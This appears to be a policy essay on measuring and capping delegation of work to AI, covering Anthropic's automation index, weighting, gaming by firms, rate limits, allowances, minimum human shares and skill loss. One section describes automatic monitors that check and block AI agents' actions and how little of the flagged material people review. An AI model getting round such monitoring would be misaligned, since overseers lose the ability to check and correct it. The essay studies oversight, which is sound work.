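Any percentage can change because its denominator changes. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks and AI leads 26 of them. AI then makes experiments so easy to run that the laboratory adds 100 more tasks, all led by AI. The index rises to 63%, although people still do the same 74 tasks. If the laboratory instead adds 30 tasks in which people oversee agents, the index falls to 20%, although AI does as much as before.

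Anthropic looked for the second effect, and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a comparison with a set of tasks from January 2026 showed no increase in wholly new work for people. So the rise to 26% does not seem to hide growth in human work that the index missed.

Statisticians who measure inflation face the same problem, because shoppers keep changing what they buy. To deal with this, statisticians price a fixed basket of goods and update it at intervals. A measure of delegation could similarly have one reading for the baseline year's tasks and another for today's. The first would show how much of the existing work had passed to AI, and the second would show who does the work that has appeared since.

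The tasks in the basket also differ in importance. If $a_i$ is 1 when AI takes decision $i$ without review and 0 when it doesn't, a weighted share is

$$D=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With equal weights, the insurance office's $D$ is 60%. Suppose the 600 unread claims are for 200 dollars each and the other 400 are for 10,000 dollars each. Weighted by money, $D$ is about 3%. Both figures are correct, and the insurer would naturally prefer the second. But money is a poor weight for a refused medical claim, and there is no agreed weight for decisions about what a laboratory studies next.

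A level threshold, such as 50%, works as long as a higher reading means more delegation. A cumulative budget or a rate limit, such as 1 point a month, also requires every point to represent about the same amount. Regulators can add radiation doses because, on the linear model, each millisievert adds the same risk. Companies probably hand over their easiest work first, so going from 80% to 81% may transfer far more influence than going from 5% to 6%. A limit in points would then be too strict at low levels of delegation and too loose at high levels.

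### Approval in name only

The insurance office's handlers sign every claim, so counting signatures would show no delegation. In software, too, a person may formally approve code that nobody has had time to understand.

According to Anthropic data reported by Mint, about 30,000 of the company's agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

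At that rate, people examined about 220 transcripts from the month in this way, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. The true share of decisions that people reviewed is higher, because engineers also supervise their own agents and a transcript can contain many decisions. Most of the billion decisions were surely trivial. Still, software did almost all the checking, and a meter would need a rule for whether a decision made by one AI system and approved by another counts as reviewed.

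If reviewers reject only one decision in a thousand, the decisions may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be checking them. Planted errors can distinguish the two. An insurer could insert 50 faulty decisions among the month's claims and count how many the handlers catch. If they catch 10, their review stops about a fifth of such errors. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the pictures of real bags.

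### Who does the rating

In Anthropic's index, Claude rates Claude's share of the work. A separate model assigns the levels, but it may have the same blind spots as the first. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

Asking staff may not be much better. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report, and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and because of how the survey framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

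Outside inspectors can do more, but the company may limit what they publish. METR drew on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with employees for its November finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points and that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail it could publish. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

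Arms inspectors have had an easier task than anyone measuring delegation to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and experts from either side could repeat the measurement. Delegation produces no comparable physical signal, even where software counts an agent's every action.

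### Once a limit depends on the figure

An AI company may currently benefit from high estimates of how much has been delegated to its product, because they suggest the product is useful. A binding limit on delegation would reverse that incentive, so estimates that had been fairly accurate, or even too high, could become too low.

The company could game the index without falsifying anything. A task that an agent completes from one instruction is at level 4, but a grader may well put the same task at level 3 if the company makes an engineer press a button after each of ten steps. The index would then fall, even though the agent decides as much as before. The company could also buy the work from a contractor whose records the index does not cover. Or it could delegate as much as possible to AI just before the baseline date to get a higher ceiling, as a town with dirtier air at the start does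 under the clean air rules.

Using several measures together makes this harder. The ten button presses would lower the index, but planted errors would show that the engineer wasn't checking anything. Auditors could also draw their own sample of tasks from the raw records and keep it secret until the period ended.

The amount of work people could still do without AI may be the hardest measure to fake. The insurer could switch its system off for a day, without warning, and count how many claims the staff settle. To do well, it would have to employ enough people who know the work and keep them in practice, which is much of the purpose of a limit on delegation. The test would cause a day of delays, and in a hospital or on a power grid it could be dangerous unless it covered one small unit at a time. None of the published measures includes such a test.

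## Applying the cases to a limit on delegation

The table compares the seven groups of limits. The last row mostly describes proposals.

| Group | Quantity | Meter | Baseline | Holder | Window | Consequence | Main way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation at work | Dose (mSv) | Personal badge | Zero when each period starts | Each worker | One and five years | No more exposure until the next period | Spreading the dose over more workers |
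| Carbon budgets | Tonnes of CO2 | National accounts and climate models | Temperature in 1850–1900 | Nobody globally, the state in Britain | Unlimited globally, five years in Britain | None globally, an explanation to Parliament in Britain | Delay, with a promise to remove CO2 later |
| Clean air increments | Added pollution (µg/m³) | Dispersion model | Air at the first permit application | Each area, first come first served | Unlimited | Refusal of a permit | Growth before the baseline date or from small sources |
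| Grid ramp limits | Change in power (MW a minute) | Electricity meter at the connection point | Output at the start of the window | Each plant or data centre | Seconds to minutes | Penalty or disconnection | Swings that cancel out between meter readings |
| Ceilings on cars, bank computers and grant applications | Number of each | A simple count | Zero each period (for banks, all machines installed) | Each maker, bank or scientist | One or two years | Refusal, or breach of a union agreement | Automation of a kind that nobody counts |
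| Software budgets | Privacy loss, money or actions | The program itself | Zero when each window starts | Each database, broker or user | A day to a lifetime | Automatic refusal | Renewal, or another account |
| Limits on AI that develops AI | Waiting days, perplexity or compute | Company records and evaluators | Last model to finish its wait, or zero compute | Each developer | 14 to 90 days, or unlimited | Model barred from research, or a stop to training | Larger steps between models |

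### What makes a limit bind

Grid ramp limits are among the firmest in the table. The operator reads the meter, deals with a manageable number of plants, and can refuse to connect one that fails its tests. The limit is based on a physical constraint, such as how fast reserve plants respond. The global carbon budget also has a good scientific basis, but no country holds a share of it and no penalty applies when it runs out.

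A limit is weaker when the party it binds controls the measurement. Apple could raise its own privacy allowance without telling anyone, whereas an outside laboratory can read a radiation badge. Limits are harder to enforce on many parties, because somebody has to watch them all. Indian unions had 58 banks to watch, but the number of AI agents isn't fixed, since anyone can start another. A limit also works better when exceeding it has an automatic consequence, as when a broker's software rejects an order before the order can lose money.

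The reason for setting a limit at a particular number matters most when someone wants to change it. The American limit of 2,500 exempt cars isn't based on any calculation about driverless cars, and the transportation secretary has asked Congress to lift it. The US regulator faced similar pressure over its dose limits for workers, but kept them because it found no better-supported risk model.

Delegation to AI does badly on all of these criteria. Companies hold most of the records, the limit would apply to every firm and user, and no theory provides a number for it. Public bodies are the easiest place to start, because auditors already have access to them and the law already defines what they may do.

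### The remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. Their cultural measures include how much widely consumed content people still create. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

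Unsupervised spending looks easiest to count, since payment companies already record payments. Complexity is a poorer measure of delegation, because laws were hard to read long before AI.

They also suggest that governments limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's autonomy in particular fields, and restricting its ownership of assets or its part in markets. Progressive taxes on AI revenue could pay for redistribution and subsidise human work in key sectors. None of these is a rate limit or a cumulative budget. Most restrict kinds of decision, which has the advantage that no one has to set a percentage. A rule that no AI system may sentence a defendant is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't cover the thousands of smaller decisions that may add up to a loss of human influence.

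Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps" while better solutions are developed, because the more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They also warn that using one institution to protect people from another can shift the problem. If the state supports citizens who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. A state that administers a cap on delegation would gain power in a similar way.

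### Why delegation is hard to undo

Several 2026 papers argue that delegating work to AI makes it harder to take the work back. *The Cognitive Divergence* describes a feedback loop in a single person. As AI gets easier to use, people hand over simpler tasks, lose practice and become less able, which makes still more tasks seem worth handing over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to supervisors, who lose the skills they need by supervising instead of doing the work.

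The next generation may never acquire those skills. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that the tasks juniors learn on are the most likely to go to AI agents first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that experts who correct an AI system's work produce training data that helps automate their own jobs.

Some evidence suggests that people lose skill when they delegate. After a group of hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during colonoscopies, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, caution that the study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. They also cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted skill at a manual approach better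 than total flying experience did. These studies show that unaided performance can decline, but not that people can't recover it.

The claim that recovery is very slow comes mainly from models. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, write $H$ for human skill and $D$ for the share of tasks delegated, both between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD.$$

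The first term is learning, which requires both practice and some existing skill. The second is forgetting. In a companion equation, delegation grows whenever AI is more capable than people, and grows faster when others are delegating too. As skill falls, the capability gap widens and delegation speeds up. Once skill $H$ is close to zero, removing the AI helps very little, because learning depends on the small constant $\varepsilon$.

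Park and colleagues say a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. This claim seems too strong even for their own model, where raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from about 78 time units to 28. Documentation, apprenticeships and training programmes all raise $\varepsilon$, and a government can pay for them.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument to public institutions. Sahoo expects them to treat human judgement as a bottleneck and bypass it until nobody has the expertise to contest what AI decides. In his simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with standard ones, such as procedures for contesting decisions. These estimates tell us little about real timing because the simulation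 describes institutions that don't exist yet. His more useful point is that such procedures need competent people to run them, and those people may be gone by the time the procedures matter most.

### A yearly limit on unreviewed decisions

Suppose a benefits agency decides a million claims a year, and AI settles 10% of them without human review. A law could let that share rise by at most 5 percentage points a year.

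The national audit office would do the counting. It could draw 2,000 decisions at random and check whether a person had opened each file and had time to change the outcome. When the true share is about 30%, the sample is accurate to within about 2 points, which is good enough for a 5-point limit but not for a 1-point limit. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, recommends a register of everything a team delegates, including the level of autonomy and the results. Auditors could compare the agency's register with their own sample.

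In the first year the agency may issue 150,000 unreviewed decisions, or 12,500 a month. Once it reaches the monthly limit, software could automatically send any further claims that month to a person.

The simplest way to evade the limit is to have people approve decisions without reading them, which planted errors can expose. The agency could also inflate the total number of decisions. If it starts counting 200,000 address changes that staff sign, the 15% limit rises from 150,000 to 180,000, so it can issue 30,000 more unreviewed decisions on claims. A fixed list of what counts as a decision would prevent that. The agency may also treat the limit as a target, because it loses any of its 5 percentage points that it doesn't use this year.

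If the agency would otherwise go straight to 90%, the limit requires 750,000 extra reviews in the first year. At 20 minutes each, that is a year's work for about 150 people. The extra reviews end after 15 years and take about 1,200 years of staff time in total.

The reviews also find fewer errors as the AI improves, a tendency that *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes in general terms. If the AI gets 5% of claims wrong and reviewers catch half the errors, finding one error takes an average of 40 reviews, or about 13 hours. If the AI gets only 0.5% wrong, it takes about 133 hours. Pressure to drop the limit would therefore grow each year.

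In return, the public gets 18 years before the agency could reach 100%, and a fault in the system would affect fewer people in the early years. But the limit doesn't set a level at which the increases must stop.

### A total allowance and a vote

A total allowance does have a stopping point. If the same agency could go 20 points above its baseline of 10%, it would have to stop at 30% until the legislature voted to let it continue. At 5 points a year, it would need that vote after four years.

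The same auditors could do the counting. Enforcement would rely mainly on the default, because the limit would stay in place if the legislature did nothing. A British government that exceeds its carbon budget, by contrast, has to explain itself.

An agency could raise its baseline by automating as much as possible before the baseline date, or by merging with a more automated agency, much as American states can redraw their clean air areas. Suppose an agency with a baseline of 10% and a ceiling of 30% joins one of the same size with a baseline of 50%. The joint baseline is 30% and the joint ceiling is 50%, so the first agency can go to 50% if the other stays where it is.

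A bigger danger is that legislators will approve every request. The US Congress has raised the federal debt ceiling dozens of times. Sahoo wants supermajorities to protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term risks, and the same requirement would make it harder to increase the allowance routinely. But it would also let a minority block a system that works well. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on legislation, in which case the vote itself would be partly delegated. That is a reason to set the allowance low enough that the first vote comes early, while members and their staff can still judge the question themselves.

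The allowance costs little until it runs out. After that, the agency has to pay reviewers even if its system is excellent, and claimants may wait longer for decisions. Legislative time is also scarce, so if 300 public bodies reached their limits in the same few years, members would probably vote on them in batches and look closely at very few.

### A minimum share of work for people

The minimum human share has the best precedents. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

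Gan and Gan explain why an organisation might not keep enough practice without such a rule. In their model, staff and an automated checker both look for errors. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation spends less on practice. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors normally and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the best, it catches 99.3% normally but only 21.5% when the checker fails. The organisation chooses this even though it bears the full cost of its errors, because failures are fairly rare. These figures come from a model, and the gap shrinks to 6 points after ten periods of retraining.

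The share of work is only a rough guide to skill, so Gan and Gan would set the minimum by a test. Their measure of skill is

$$d'=z(\text{share of errors caught})-z(\text{share of false alarms}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on the normal curve. Catching 50% of errors with 5% false alarms requires a $d'$ of 1.64, and catching 90% requires 2.93. In the model, expertise adds to the square of $d'$, and untrained people start at 0.25. The higher target therefore needs a score of 8.31 from training instead of 2.46, or more than three times as much expertise.

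The organisation also needs a margin, because retraining takes time. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training has no effect until the fourth month, they have to start with $1/0.9^3=1.37$ times the required skill.

For the benefits agency, outside examiners could test staff without AI help on settled claims with planted errors. If too few staff passed, the agency would have to return work to people until enough did. It would be tempted to give people only the easiest claims, or to overlook staff who quietly used AI, so someone else should choose the claims at random and supervise the tests. Hours of practice need checking too. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

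If people decided 20% of the claims from scratch, at an hour each, the agency would need about 120 staff. They could not take over all million claims at once, but they could train others. Suppose each experienced person can train two more in a year, and those two can then do the same. The 120 would become 360 after one year and 1,080 after two, well above the 600 needed for all the claims. If the agency kept only 2% of the work with people, its 12 staff would take nearly four years to grow to 600, a little more than twice as long as the 120 would take, but with a tenth of the initial staff. If the agency kept no people on this work, it would have to find trainers elsewhere before it could begin to recover.

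The two models differ on how large a minimum is worthwhile. In Gan and Gan's model, a requirement to catch at least half the errors during a failure adds nothing to the cost with the weaker checkers and about 15% with the best. In Park and colleagues' model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI nearly doubles their skill, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. The requirement has to be 40% for skill to pass 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

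A limit on delegation may also harm claimants. If people get 5% of claims wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong, sending 200,000 claims a year to people causes 6,000 extra errors. Staff could practise on copies of claims that the AI has already settled, which avoids those errors but may teach less because nothing is at stake.

### Whether the harm adds up

Harm from delegation may not add up as radiation doses do. Suppose two hospitals in a town each employ radiologists who can read scans without AI. If one hospital dismisses its radiologists, the other's can help when the AI fails, but if both do, nobody can help. Either step alone does little harm, but the two together do a lot. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar effects between whole systems, because companies with more economic power can use it to influence the state and culture.

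The harm may also be sudden. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that a person's unaided performance holds up until they have delegated a certain amount, then drops sharply. The amount differs from person to person, so a group average can hide the drop. Suppose five officers lose their skill after delegating 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 claims. Their average falls in even steps, which looks like steady decay. An allowance of 500 claims each would be too high for the first two officers and stricter than necessary for the other three.

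Park and colleagues' equation shows how much a safe number could depend on things nobody has measured well. If a law holds delegation at $D$, and the tiny $\varepsilon$ is left out, learning and forgetting balance at

$$H=1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.013 and $\beta$ at 0.004 from school mathematics results in 15 countries. With those values, skill settles at 0.90 when 25% of tasks are delegated, 0.69 at 50% and 0.28 at 70%, and reaches zero at about 76%. Raising delegation from 50% to 70% therefore lowers skill more than raising it from zero to 50%. But the confidence interval for $\alpha$ runs from 0.008 to 0.038, so skill could reach zero anywhere from 67% to 90%.

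Even this range may be less certain than it looks, because the estimates use internet access as a stand-in for delegation. Park and colleagues also predict a sudden collapse once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, but they describe that threshold as a hypothesis from the model. AI passed the threshold in 2023 by their benchmark scores.

The yearly limit of 5 points and the allowance of 20 are therefore little more than guesses. A legislature could defend them as ways to slow delegation and force a review, but not as a boundary between safe and unsafe. The minimum human share has a firmer basis, since an agency can work out how many errors its staff must catch and how long it would take to train more staff.

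### Does adoption already have a speed limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the outside world already limits the speed of AI. Narayanan defends the claim in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who is more worried about sudden change. He argues that AI often has to learn a job by doing real work inside organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences, and that this takes time however capable the model is. As AI takes over some tasks, jobs shift towards those it cannot yet do, so he expects the transformation to take decades.

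On this view, a legal limit is unnecessary and possibly harmful. Narayanan thinks governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom over speculative risks. He prefers measurement, which would show whether the risks were real.

Cotra replies that Narayanan is describing how long AI takes to reach the last and most cautious users, whereas she worries about the first dangerous uses. AI companies could use their systems mostly for their own research, so the rest of the world would see little until a very capable system arrived. She asks what he would think if records from inside those companies showed AI leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan says this would substantially change his views. The steep rise in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is partial evidence of such a shift, although people still supervised the work.

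A slow pace also doesn't answer the worry about gradual disempowerment, because that worry is about the total amount delegated. Narayanan expects a world where companies cannot compete without relying heavily on AI, though he doubts that this is a safety risk. If he is right about the pace, a legal rate limit set above it would rarely stop anyone, and its main expense would be measuring delegation. He supports such measurement anyway, so it could begin before the two sides agree on a limit.

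### Lost benefits and rivals

A cap on delegation harms people even if it works. People wait longer for benefits or a diagnosis, and taxpayers fund work that a machine could do better. Those losses are certain and immediate, whereas the loss of influence it is meant to prevent may never happen.

A cap does more harm to a country whose rivals don't have one. If one country's economy grows by 2% a year under a cap and another's by 4% without one, the second economy grows by 47% relative to the first over 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the most powerful economies might then be the ones whose people had lost the most influence. A strict national cap could therefore reduce the influence of the people it was meant to protect.

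This is a strong argument against a cap on the whole economy. It is weaker against a cap on a benefits office or a planning department, which has no foreign competitor, though its costs still fall on taxpayers. Limits could also apply only to abilities that are worth keeping. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* lists those that are difficult to reacquire, hard to replace, or especially useful when AI fails. For example, a country whose people can run its power grid by hand is somewhat better protected against a cyberattack than a more automated rival.

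### Who holds the power

Others would say that the amount delegated is the wrong thing to limit. An agency that automates 80% of its decisions may leave citizens with more influence than one that automates 20%, if the first follows rules set by an elected parliament, allows appeals and is free to change suppliers, while the second answers to a dictator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that delegation alone doesn't disempower people if they keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) adds that people already depend on pilots, judges and farmers, and that delegation can expand what people can do.

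On this view, governments should focus on competition law, rights of appeal and public control of important systems. A cap might even help the wrong people, for example by keeping an official who treats claimants badly in a job that a machine would do more fairly.

The amount delegated can change who holds power, however. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that relies on human police and soldiers needs their cooperation, and they can refuse an order. If machines replace them, whoever controls the machines needs fewer people to agree. Delegating the payroll does not have this effect, so a single percentage limit for all government work would not distinguish between the two.

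Rights of appeal and replacement also depend on people who can use them. If the only staff able to judge a disputed claim left ten years ago, whoever hears the appeal has to ask the AI. The argument about power is therefore a much stronger objection to a general cap than to a minimum human share, which keeps some staff practiced at judging such claims.
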